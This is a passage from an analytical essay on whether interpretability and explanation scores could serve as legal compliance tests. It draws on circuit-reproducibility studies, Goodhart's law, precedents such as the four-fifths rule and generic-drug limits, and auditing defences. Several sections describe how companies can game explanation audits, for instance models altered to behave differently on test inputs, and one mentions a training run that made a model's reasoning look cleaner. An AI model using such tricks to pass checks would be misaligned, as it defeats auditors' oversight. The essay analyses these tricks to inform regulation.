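Wu and colleagues reduce the noise by changing how the search scores connections. The standard method, called EAP-IG, shifts the input in small steps from an altered sentence to the original one. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to a connection's activity. It then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in activity. Their method, CEAP, does the multiplication separately at each step:

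EAP-IG score = total change in activity × average sensitivity

CEAP score = Σ (sensitivity at each step × change in activity during that step)

Suppose a connection's activity rises by 4 in the first of two steps and stays the same in the second, while the output's sensitivity to it is 1 in the first step and 5 in the second. EAP-IG gives 4 × 3 = 12, and CEAP gives (1 × 4) + (5 × 0) = 4. The CEAP score makes more sense because the output became highly sensitive to the connection only after its activity had stopped changing.

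The comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG covered four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, it used four samples of 1,000 examples and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's, or about as much. This improvement is useful, but it reduces only the noise from resampling.

Different wordings seem to activate different circuits in the model itself, and a better scoring method can't remove a real difference. In GPT-2 small, sentences that tested grammatical agreement fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with the circuits for the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. Paraphrasing had a smaller effect in Méloux and colleagues' study, perhaps because they averaged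 each circuit over many examples. If a bank's model reads applicants' letters, two analysts using different styles of letter could submit different circuits and both be right about the letters they tested.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee that a circuit will stay the same after small changes to the data. Their method deletes examples at random, runs an ordinary search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part enters the circuit only if the runs select it consistently enough, and the method leaves out any part on which they disagree. If τ is the required level of consistency and p is the chance of deleting each example, the guarantee covers this many added, removed or replaced examples:

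r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down

The main experiments on images used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives r = 1. The experiment on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small used τ = 0.90 and p = 0.95, which gives r = 9. The guarantee has a confidence level of 99.9%.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds for each of 100 kinds of object in an image classifier. The average overlap was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least consistent kinds. The circuits were also smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. Reusing calculations kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single search, so the extra computation would not be a serious objection.

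This is excellent repeatability, but all 40 runs used the same photographs, search method and settings. The guarantee covered a change to one of the 50 photographs in the dataset for each kind of object. A second analyst who collected her own photographs would replace all 50. When Anani and colleagues repeated the search on unusual photographs of the same objects, their circuits generally remained more similar than ordinary ones, but the guarantee doesn't cover that change. It also doesn't cover changes of ablation method or metric, which cause much of the disagreement between analysts.

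### How much a regulator would have to prescribe

The overlap figures from these studies are not strictly comparable, because the models, tasks and circuit sizes differ. But the overlap was highest when only the random seed changed and lowest when all the settings did:

| Study | What differed between circuits | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues | Random seed (image classifier) | 0.97 |
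| Méloux and colleagues | Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |
| Méloux and colleagues | Newly generated data | 0.79 |
| Makou and colleagues | New examples with equally common words | 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model |
| Méloux and colleagues | Bootstrapped data | 0.56 |
| Mahale | Any of seven settings | 0.14 |

A regulator could probably get consistent circuits by prescribing the data, wording, ablation method, metric, circuit size and software. The analysts would then agree largely because they had followed the same instructions, so the regulator would need separate evidence that the instructions identify the parts the model uses. Compiled networks, whose correct circuits are known, could provide some of that evidence, but they are far simpler than a bank's language model.

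None of these studies had several independent teams analyse the same model in their usual way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an influential neuroscience study in which research groups analysed the same brain-scan data to answer the same question and got different results. Repeating this exercise with a credit model would measure how much real analysts disagree, which a grid of every defensible setting can only suggest.

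## How a score can rise while the explanation gets no better

These tests leave choices open to whoever runs them, which in research mostly leads to disagreement. Once money depends on the result, a company can pick the analysis that suits it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments try to use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

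A company that needs a higher explanation score can change the test's settings, the explanation, the model, or the behaviour it chooses to explain. None of these changes requires dishonesty. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) notes that people can manipulate explanation scores unintentionally, and Google's Gemini 4 training run accidentally made a model's reasoning look cleaner.

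### Picking the best of many settings

Suppose a provider could defend 20 different settings for a test, and its system's scores under them follow a normal distribution. If it runs all 20 and reports the highest, the expected result is:

Expected best score = average score + 1.87 × standard deviation

The multiplier is 1.16 for five settings and 2.51 for a hundred. With a standard deviation of 5 and a limit of 80, as in the earlier worked example, reporting the best of 20 settings adds about 9 points to the score on average. A system with an average score of 70 would pass about 2% of the time with one randomly chosen setting, but 37% of the time if the provider reported the best of 20.

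These figures assume that the scores are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the gain falls to 1.32 standard deviations, which is still more than 6 points. An honest analyst can get much of this gain by trying a few baseline values, deciding that the low scores look like errors, and keeping the setting that seems to work.

The same explanation can score higher or lower depending on what replaces the removed pixels. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reports that one attribution method's insertion-minus-deletion score on an image classifier was 0.261 when the replacement was a blurred copy of the image, 0.429 when it was noise and 0.466 when it was zero. If the law required 0.4, the same explanations would pass with noise or zero and fail with the blurred copy. The three methods compared in this way kept the same order with every replacement, so the ranking was steadier than the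 scores. Picard and colleagues found much less stable rankings when they tested more methods and more replacements.

### Explanations built to score well

Some scores are so easy to satisfy that an explanation can do well without containing any information about the model. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, studied heat maps that show which parts of an image a classifier relied on. A common score for these maps, average drop, measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the parts the map marks. If y is the model's confidence on the full image and o is its confidence on the marked parts:

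Average drop = average of max(0, y − o) / y

Average increase is the share of images on which confidence rises instead. To show the weakness of both scores, the researchers invented Fake-CAM, which marks the whole image as important except for the pixel in the top left corner. They tested it on 50,000 photographs with a classifier called VGG-16:

| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
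|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15% | 45.5% | 32.9 |
| Score-CAM | 26.1% | 24.8% | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.4% | 5.9% | 11.1 |

Fake-CAM beat every real method on the first two scores, because a model that sees nearly the whole image will give nearly the same answer. The equivalent for a refused loan would be a letter that listed every field on the form as a reason. Fake-CAM didn't get a misleadingly high score on the deletion test, which depends on the order of the pixels, because it hardly ranks them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025), a survey of the field, still lists average drop and average increase among the commonly used scores.

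Circuits can also contain unnecessary parts that a minimality test may miss. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which one part of a circuit carries the right answer and two others carry an identical irrelevant signal. The output combines the parts so that the two irrelevant signals cancel. Removing either one spoils the output, so a test that removes one part at a time finds all three necessary. Removing both leaves a correct circuit with a single part.

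A more ambitious approach is to train explanations on the score itself. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* trains a second network to rank pixels in a way that improves the insertion and deletion curves. Its method had the highest average score across four image classifiers, 0.494 against 0.455 for the next best method, although it came fifth on one of them. The approach is legitimate, since training on the curves would be the obvious way to get faithful explanations if they measured faithfulness perfectly.

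The researchers therefore ran other checks. Their attributions changed little when they added noise to the image and almost completely when they randomised the model's weights, as they should. On one classifier, replacing the top-ranked 17% of the image was enough to change the model's answer, compared with 24% for an established method.

These results are encouraging but not very independent. The last check replaces pixels with zero, so it is close to another deletion test. The second network reads the model's internal activity, so randomising the model scrambles that network's input and would almost always change its attributions. None of the checks can rule out that the second network has partly learned how the classifier reacts to damaged images, which accounted for most of the insertion score in Picard and colleagues' experiments. Testing whether the attributions help people predict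 the classifier's outputs would be more informative.

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a system by trial and error to find a circuit in GPT-2 small by removing connections. Its reward rose as the circuit shrank, but it received a heavy penalty if faithfulness fell below a target. Because such a system might reach the target in an unintended way, Khadka added three checks. The circuit should contain the parts that earlier researchers had found by hand, removing it from the model should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should fail.

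The circuits did well on all three checks, but a heavily padded circuit would too. For sentences where GPT-2 small has to predict a word like "he" or "she", the system kept 628 connections, including all seven parts known from earlier work. The network has only 158 parts, and 628 random connections would have 1,256 ends, about eight per part, so they would touch nearly all of them. An older search method found a circuit for the same behaviour with 67 connections and a faithfulness of 0.94. Any larger circuit that included those 67 would probably pass the removal check.

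The system also made sixteen attempts at each circuit and kept the most faithful one. This is a sensible way to search, but a company that did it would need to score the chosen circuit again on new examples, because the highest of sixteen scores is probably partly due to luck.

### Models that score better without deciding differently

A company can also leave the explanation alone and change the model. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this with models that classify text, and kept the predictions and explanations for ordinary test texts the same. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose for every way of choosing the important words:

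| How the words were chosen | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The average gain was 0.59 on film reviews and 0.63 on a set of yes/no questions. Random words scored far higher on an altered model than any real method did on the original.

A comprehensiveness score can rise while the explanation gets no better because the score depends on how the model responds to texts with words missing. These texts are recognisably different from ordinary ones, and nobody submits them in normal use, so the model's answers to them can change a great deal without affecting any real decision.

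Adding sufficiency doesn't help. Hsia and colleagues define it so that higher is better, which makes the sum of the two scores:

[f(x) − f(x without R)] + [f(R alone) − f(x)] = f(R alone) − f(x without R)

The total does not depend on the complete text x, only on two texts that no user would write, and it cannot exceed 1. Its average on film reviews rose from 0.14 to 0.78. The researchers also used explanations that leaked the answer to get the best possible scores on a second set of measures, which was designed to catch such leaks. Other researchers have built models that cause explanation methods to misidentify which features matter.

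Car makers have exploited a test in the same way. Regulators used to measure exhaust fumes in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full pollution controls only then. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

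The European Union later added emissions tests on real roads. A deletion test has no equivalent, because it always requires an input with something missing. Changing the postcode on a genuine loan application is closer to real conditions, because the altered application looks like any other, so the bank would find it much harder to treat it differently.

### Choosing what to explain

Some behaviours are easier to explain than others. Khadka left out induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence, because its circuit in GPT-2 small is spread over too many connections for the search, which could handle 3,000 candidates when induction needed about 16,000. Khadka disclosed this, and the decision was reasonable for research on a search method. If a company did the same in a filing without drawing attention to it, the filing would leave out the lowest score.

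Suppose a bank's model has ten behaviours worth explaining. Six have circuits with a faithfulness of 0.95, and four have circuits with 0.50. The average is 0.77, but if the bank chooses which explanations to file, it can file only the first six and report 0.95. Whatever the scores, it would probably rather explain how the model reads income than how it uses postcodes.

### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

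Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than badly designed scores. They consider methods such as LIME, which explain single decisions after the fact, when applied to models that use tables of data about people. Such explanations can work well when everyone has the same goal, for instance when a company and a group of doctors develop a tool for detecting skin cancer. But a bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to give her one that she can't challenge.

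The legal purpose of an explanation is to let people trust, contest or learn from a decision, and a false explanation is useless for all three. But Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, only many defensible summaries of how the output depends on the input. The bank can choose among these summaries by selecting the explanation method, its parameters, the exact model and the reference data.

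Their experiments show how much freedom this gives. In a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, each giving a change that would have led to a different result. On diabetes data, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their attributions could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. In a small made-up example, comparing a person with the whole population instead of her own group moved almost all the importance from one feature to another.

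An inspector can't easily correct this. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, she must be able to run the model on inputs of her choice. Bordt and colleagues say that once she can do that, she should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups.

I think this would be too quick as a case against every explanation duty.

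Bordt and colleagues' argument applies better to explanations given to a refused applicant than to those required by Article 13 of the AI Act, which a software company gives to the bank that uses its system. Bordt and colleagues treat the software company and the bank as one party. But a bank loses money on bad loans, so it wants the software company's explanations to be right, and it can often change supplier if they aren't.

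Even when a decision has many possible explanations, an inspector can rerun the model to catch a false statement about what would have changed the decision. It is harder to stop a bank that has a hundred true explanations from choosing the one least likely to lead to a complaint.

Seth and Sankarapu start from the same weakness but conclude instead that researchers, companies and regulators should develop standard scores for each sector that resist manipulation. They doubt that anyone can establish compliance with Article 13 without such scores. A standard could stop a company from choosing the method and reference data, but the company would still choose the model. Seth and Sankarapu also describe what the scores should be like but don't provide one.

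Explanations are still useful when an inspector can test the model directly. She can compare approval rates for men and women without any explanation, but she may not think to compare them by the branch where people applied until a list of reasons, even a self-serving one, gives her the idea. Applicants usually can't run the model, so they can't test it directly. Bordt and colleagues accept that researchers still need to work out how much an inspector can learn from queries alone. They expect simple, readable models to be harder to manipulate, but know of no research that has tested this.

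### What an auditor can block

If an auditor picks the settings after the company has submitted its system, the company can no longer gain by reporting the best of 20 scores. She can also test the system on her own loan applications, so that the company can't tune its explanations to known cases. She has to keep those applications secret and replace them regularly. The main drawback is that this requires an auditor, while the AI Act lets many providers certify their own systems. Picking the settings late also works poorly if she chooses from a short, familiar list. The method in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, for example, was trained with parts of the input replaced by blur, noise and zeros, and it beat the two methods compared with it on all three. No choice of replacement helps much against a model altered to detect incomplete inputs.

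Repeating the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights is a simple way to catch explanations that ignore the model. Fake-CAM fails this check because it produces the same map for both models. Real methods can have trouble too. Bordt and colleagues found that attributions for a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same classifier trained on random labels. But an explanation can depend on the model and still be misleading, so this check does little to catch tuned attributions or altered models.

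Using several scores at once can block tricks that exploit only one of them. Poppi and colleagues combine average drop with complexity, the amount of the image a map marks, and coherency, which is high if the map stays the same when the method runs again on only the marked parts:

Combined score = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)]

If any of the three components is close to zero, the combined score is too. On a scale of 0 to 100, Fake-CAM scores 0.01 because it marks almost the whole image, while Score-CAM scores 81.7 on the same classifier.

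A slightly better fake could still score well. Suppose a map always marks the central 40% of the picture, and the model loses 30% of its confidence on average when given only that part. Because the map never changes, its coherency is 1, and the combined score is 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.7), or 73 out of 100. Grad-CAM, a real method, scored 53.5 on VGG-16. The random-network check would detect this fake, so the two defences work better together.

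Extra scores add little if they share a weakness, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do. Adding scores also makes an honest company more likely to fail at least one. A lawful system with a 5% chance of failing each of five independent tests has a 23% chance of failing one or more.

Access to the weights, code and training data gives an auditor the best chance of finding a model that behaves differently under test. She can look for parts of the system that respond to incomplete inputs, and rerun past decisions to confirm that the bank uses the model it submitted. Bordt and colleagues agree that reviewing the code could reveal some deliberate manipulation. But if the bank chose the model with the most convenient explanations from several equally accurate ones, they see no clear grounds for an auditor to object. This access also exposes trade secrets and is expensive because it requires specialists.

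### Scores backed by proof

A mathematical proof offers a different kind of protection. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of small networks to prove minimum levels of accuracy in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks did this by giving much more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that got the most.

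One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which requires no understanding. An explanation allows a shorter proof, because it shows which inputs the researchers can treat together. Wherever the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, they assume that this part does as much damage as it possibly could. The average results were:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
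|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

A wrong or vague explanation can only lower the guarantee. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof. A company could do the same and report the best result without misleading anyone, because every valid proof gives a true minimum. An ordinary score doesn't give a true minimum, so reporting the best of many could mislead.

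The regulator would also have to limit the length of the proof, since the longest one gives the best guarantee but explains nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the guarantee as a measure of accuracy and the length as a measure of simplicity. It is not obvious how much accuracy a regulator should give up for simplicity.

The harder problem is that worst-case errors grow from layer to layer. Suppose an explanation misses an effect of up to 0.01 in each layer, and each layer could at worst double any error it receives. The largest possible error after n layers is:

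0.01 × (2ⁿ − 1)

After 12 layers this is about 41, too large to constrain an estimate that must lie between 0 and 1. The real errors may mostly cancel, but the researchers can't assume so without understanding why.

Researchers used to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a network that translates activity in many layers into a shared set of features. In a small model that writes children's stories, the proof gave a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

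Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit stays within a set distance of the full network for every input in a continuous range, or for every value the ablated parts could take over that range. This removes much of the freedom to choose a convenient replacement value. Their proofs cover image models small enough for current verification software. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses software that either confirms that a simple description matches a circuit on every input in a stated set or returns a counterexample. Verifying whole language models is expressly outside its scope.

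Guarantees are still weak for larger models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied networks that imitate parts of a language model using readable features, like the networks behind attribution graphs. Of the 20 most active features in one GPT-2 layer, they could prove for only two or three that the feature would stay among the most active when words were replaced with synonyms. This is partly due to the model itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. Special training reduced the proven gap between the imitation and the model by about 90%, but the software can't yet carry a proof through the full network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which certifies how attention behaves around a given input, also finds that its guarantees get looser as models get wider.

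*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that proof methods certify how a model or circuit behaves without identifying a unique correct circuit, so a proof doesn't establish that an explanation is the only right one. The company also chooses what to prove. A bank could prove that changing an applicant's telephone number never moves her estimate by more than 0.01, without filing anything about the effect of her postcode.

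## Ways to write an explanation score into law

A law that relied on an explanation score would need more than a pass mark. Someone would have to choose the formula, the baseline value and the test cases, and replace them when researchers found a fault. Companies that failed would go to court, and a judge would need something to review. A legislature could divide this work in at least five ways:

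| Legal form | Who fixes the settings | How the rule changes | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number in the statute | The legislature | A new statute | Whether the company met the number, and whether the statute is constitutional |
| A purpose in the statute, with the number left to a regulator or standards body | The regulator or standards body | A new regulation or standard | Also whether the regulator had the authority and followed the right procedure |
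| A duty to publish a score and its spread | The company, within a set reporting format | A new format | Whether the figures are true and complete |
| A duty to show that a claim survives other defensible settings | The company proposes a list, and the regulator can add to it | The list changes as methods change | Whether the list left out a reasonable setting |
| Expert review without a number | The reviewer | Professional practice changes | Whether the reviewer was competent and independent and gave adequate reasons |

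### Numbers in statutes and regulations

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how American law could define the most advanced AI models, compares statutes with regulations. A statute is hard to pass, but it has more democratic legitimacy and is open to fewer legal challenges. A statute suits a threshold like 10²⁶ training operations, which a developer can count. An explanation score involves many more technical details, and correcting any of them would require the legislature to amend the statute. For instance, if a statute had adopted the "soft" sufficiency test for language models, companies could have kept exploiting the flaw that Huang and Chan found until the legislature acted.

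A regulator can usually move faster, though not always fast enough. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial computers soon exceeded the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A regulator that uses explanation scores may also need to replace the measure as well as the number. In the United States, changing a regulation normally means publishing a proposal and answering public comments, which takes from several months to several years.

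The regulator also needs clear authority. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended the doctrine that courts must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. The Department of Energy had decided that "small electric motor" covered motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers argued that the limit was 1 horsepower. In 2011 a court upheld the department's definition because it was reasonable. Today the court would choose the better reading itself, unless Congress had given the department power to define the term.

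A statute that required only "faithful explanations" would invite the same kind of dispute about any score an agency chose. If the statute told the agency to set a maximum deletion score, the agency's authority would be clear, but it might be unable to switch to a prediction test later. Congress could avoid both problems by stating a purpose, such as helping applicants find and contest mistakes, and expressly letting the agency choose and replace the measure. A stated purpose would also help satisfy the constitutional rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. That rule is easy to meet now, but the Supreme Court may tighten it.

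The EU's AI Act leaves technical details to the European standards bodies. Under Article 40, a system that follows the official European standards, known as harmonised standards, is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The standards bodies could therefore introduce an explanation score without any change to the Act. The Court of Justice could still interpret a standard containing such a score, because it held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that it can interpret harmonised standards as part of EU law.

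### The four-fifths rule for hiring

American employment law has used a simple numerical test for decades. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, compare the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups:

Ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure disadvantages a group. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

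The ratio is unreliable in small samples. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.80 and the employer passes. Hiring one fewer woman lowers it to 0.60. Even if every applicant has the same 50% chance of being hired, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time with 10 applicants in each group, about 11% of the time with 100, and almost never with 1,000.

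Large samples have the opposite problem. An employer that hires 10,000 of 20,000 men and 8,200 of 20,000 women has a ratio of 0.82, which is above the 0.80 threshold, although chance is very unlikely to produce such a difference. The guidelines therefore allow exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.80 may count if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice. This makes the four-fifths figure closer to a trigger for investigation than a pass mark.

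Like the ratio of selection rates, explanation scores are subject to sampling error and need a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. But two investigators with the same hiring records should get the same ratio, unless they disagree about who counts as an applicant, because they don't have to choose a baseline value or a simulator. The ratio also directly measures whether the employer selects one group less often, which is what the investigators want to know. An employer generally has to change whom it hires to improve the ratio, whereas a company can raise its comprehensiveness score without changing any decisions.

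Even this rule may be rescinded, for reasons unrelated to its arithmetic. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. The government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July, though the law firm NT Lakis expects little practical effect on private employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main enforcement agency, has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but had not yet issued a rule.

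Former EEOC leaders dispute the Justice Department's opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that it goes against many years of Supreme Court decisions and relies on a concurrence that only one justice signed. Whichever side is right, a number in agency guidelines depends on the legal theory behind it. A regulator's explanation score could likewise lose its legal basis if a court decided that the statute required a different kind of explanation.

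### The bioequivalence limits for generic drugs

Drug regulation is a more demanding precedent. A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States usually has to show that the drug delivers its active ingredient into the blood much as the original does. In a typical study, healthy volunteers take both drugs at different times. Researchers measure the total amount absorbed and the peak concentration, then calculate the ratio of the generic to the original for each measure.

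The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires the whole 90% confidence interval for each ratio to lie between 80% and 125%. The upper limit is 125% because the researchers work with logarithms, which treat proportional differences symmetrically: if one drug delivers 80% as much as another, the second delivers 125% as much as the first. In a standard study where n volunteers each take both drugs, the interval is:

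90% interval = exp[ln(ratio) ± t × s × √(2/n)]

Here s measures how much one person's results vary between occasions, and t is a statistical multiplier that depends on the study's size. Suppose s is 0.25 and the generic delivers an average of 95% as much as the original. With 24 volunteers, t is about 1.72 and the interval runs from 84% to 108%, so the drug passes. With 12 volunteers, t is about 1.81 and the interval runs from 79% to 114%, so the drug fails even though its average is the same.

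Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the company, which must pay for a larger study if it wants a narrower interval. A generic that actually delivered only 80% as much would have at most a 5% chance of passing. In the statistical tests that Shi and colleagues proposed for circuits, uncertainty counts in the circuit's favor.

A regulator could use the FDA's approach for prediction tests. Suppose the law required explanations to raise loan officers' accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. With 1,470 independent predictions in each group and accuracy of around 60%, the lower end of a 90% interval is about 3 points below the measured gain, so the bank would have to measure a gain of about 8 points to pass.

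But the interval accounts only for chance variation among the volunteers, or among the predictions, and not for the analyst's choice of method, so the FDA also publishes guidance on how to study particular drugs. Since 2009 it has required companies to submit all their bioequivalence studies of the formulation they want to sell, including those that failed. A similar rule for explanation tests would stop a company from running a test five times and filing only the best result.

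The comparison with an original drug is the hardest part of generic drug testing to copy. Researchers can measure both drugs in the same person, and because the active ingredient is the same, similar blood levels are a good reason to expect similar effects. Nobody has a correct explanation of a bank's model to compare with the one the bank files. There is also no comparable link between an explanation's score and its benefit, since Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness scores did not predict whether attributions would help people.

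The limits are partly a matter of judgement, as an explanation threshold would be. Regulators accepted that a difference of up to about 20% usually has no clinical importance, and the FDA applies tighter limits to drugs such as warfarin, a blood thinner, because small differences in dose can be dangerous. Stricter limits for some uses of AI would also be reasonable, but only if regulators knew how much harm a given drop in the score would cause.

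### Scores that researchers have proposed for compliance

Several researchers have tried to base explanation scores on the AI Act. Some of these scores rate the explanation a company gives, while others rate only the type of method that produced it.

In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues studied the Commission's original proposal for the Act. They concluded that a suitable metric should help people assess risks to their rights, work on every kind of system the Act covers, adapt to different readers' needs, and produce accessible and reproducible results. No family of metrics clearly met all these requirements. Tests with human participants were the most adaptable, but expensive and hard to reproduce.

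One metric in the survey, the degree of explainability, does rate the explanation itself. It estimates how well ordinary text answers questions about the aspects that matter. But Sovrano and colleagues treat truthfulness as a separate property and note that an explanation can be wrong and still be of high quality. A refusal letter that gave a full, clear but false account of the applicant's missed payments could therefore score higher than a short, true letter about her postcode. The metric would be relevant to whether an explanation is intelligible, but not to whether it describes the principles "actually applied".

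A scheme from April 2026 calculates a separate score for each of the Act's main explanation duties. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and brevity. They then weighted each property by how strongly they think the legal provision requires it: 1 if it is mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partly required. They sort the properties into faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and calculate:

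Group score = Σ (legal weight × property score) / Σ legal weights

Compliance score = average of the group scores

A method is eligible only if it fits the duty. Article 86 concerns individual decisions, for example, so a method that describes only a model's overall behaviour is ruled out. These are the results for Article 86 for three methods, with LIME's calculated from the published ratings:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity (brevity) | Compliance score |
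|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP is a popular attribution method that uses a rule from game theory to divide a model's output among its input features. Anchors, the method behind the earlier "bittersweet" example, has a rating of 1 out of 5 for stability, which is mandatory and has a weight of 1. It has a rating of 3 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, which is partly required and has a weight of 0.5. Its robustness score is the weighted average of the two ratings after each is divided by 5, or (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33.

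A rating of 1 means that a method does not have the property. Anchors therefore lacks a property the scheme treats as mandatory, yet it comes second for Article 86 because its explanations are short. A law would need to set a minimum rating for each mandatory property, or a method could make up for failing one with high ratings on others. Dividing by 5 also means that a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.20.

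The ratings are a matter of opinion. The researchers had ChatGPT suggest initial values, then checked them against the literature and changed every one. They varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings stayed the same, but this didn't test the ratings. With a 4 for brevity instead of a 5, Anchors would have scored 0.61 and dropped from second place to fifth. SHAP has a 4 for resistance to manipulation, although *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites evidence that a company can make SHAP attribute a model's decisions to harmless features while the model relies on sensitive ones.

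Above all, the scheme rates methods, not the explanations they produce. Suppose one bank uses SHAP to compare a refused applicant with the average applicant, another uses it with a carefully chosen reference group, and a third alters the SHAP numbers before sending the letter. All three get 0.80 because they use the same method. The scheme is useful as a guide to choosing a method, which is how the researchers present the scores. They don't present them as proof of compliance.

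Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, scores explanations decision by decision:

Quality = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

With SHAP, confidence is the share of variation in the prediction that the top features account for. Agreement compares the rankings from SHAP and LIME, and stability measures whether similar decisions keep getting similar explanations. The system's overall score is the share of decisions for which no available explanation reaches a minimum quality. In a case study of a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day, this share was 23% overall but 62% in the highest-risk category. A regulator could usefully require scores to be broken down by risk category, because the average can be acceptable even when the most important decisions are poorly explained.

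This comes closer to rating what a company files, but an explanation can still score well and be wrong. SHAP and LIME may agree because they share a weakness, and a misleading explanation can be stable. The organisation also sets its own minimum. The case study is weak evidence because its figures are inconsistent. Pathak reports that the share of poorly explained decisions rose by 0.8 percentage points a week for a year. That adds up to about 42 points, so a share that ended at 23% would have had to start below zero.

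Seth and Sankarapu call for a core set of standard metrics, for properties such as fidelity and robustness, and additional metrics for each sector. The sector metrics are partly an answer to critics who think universal metrics are unrealistic, since a hospital and a financial auditor need different things from an explanation.

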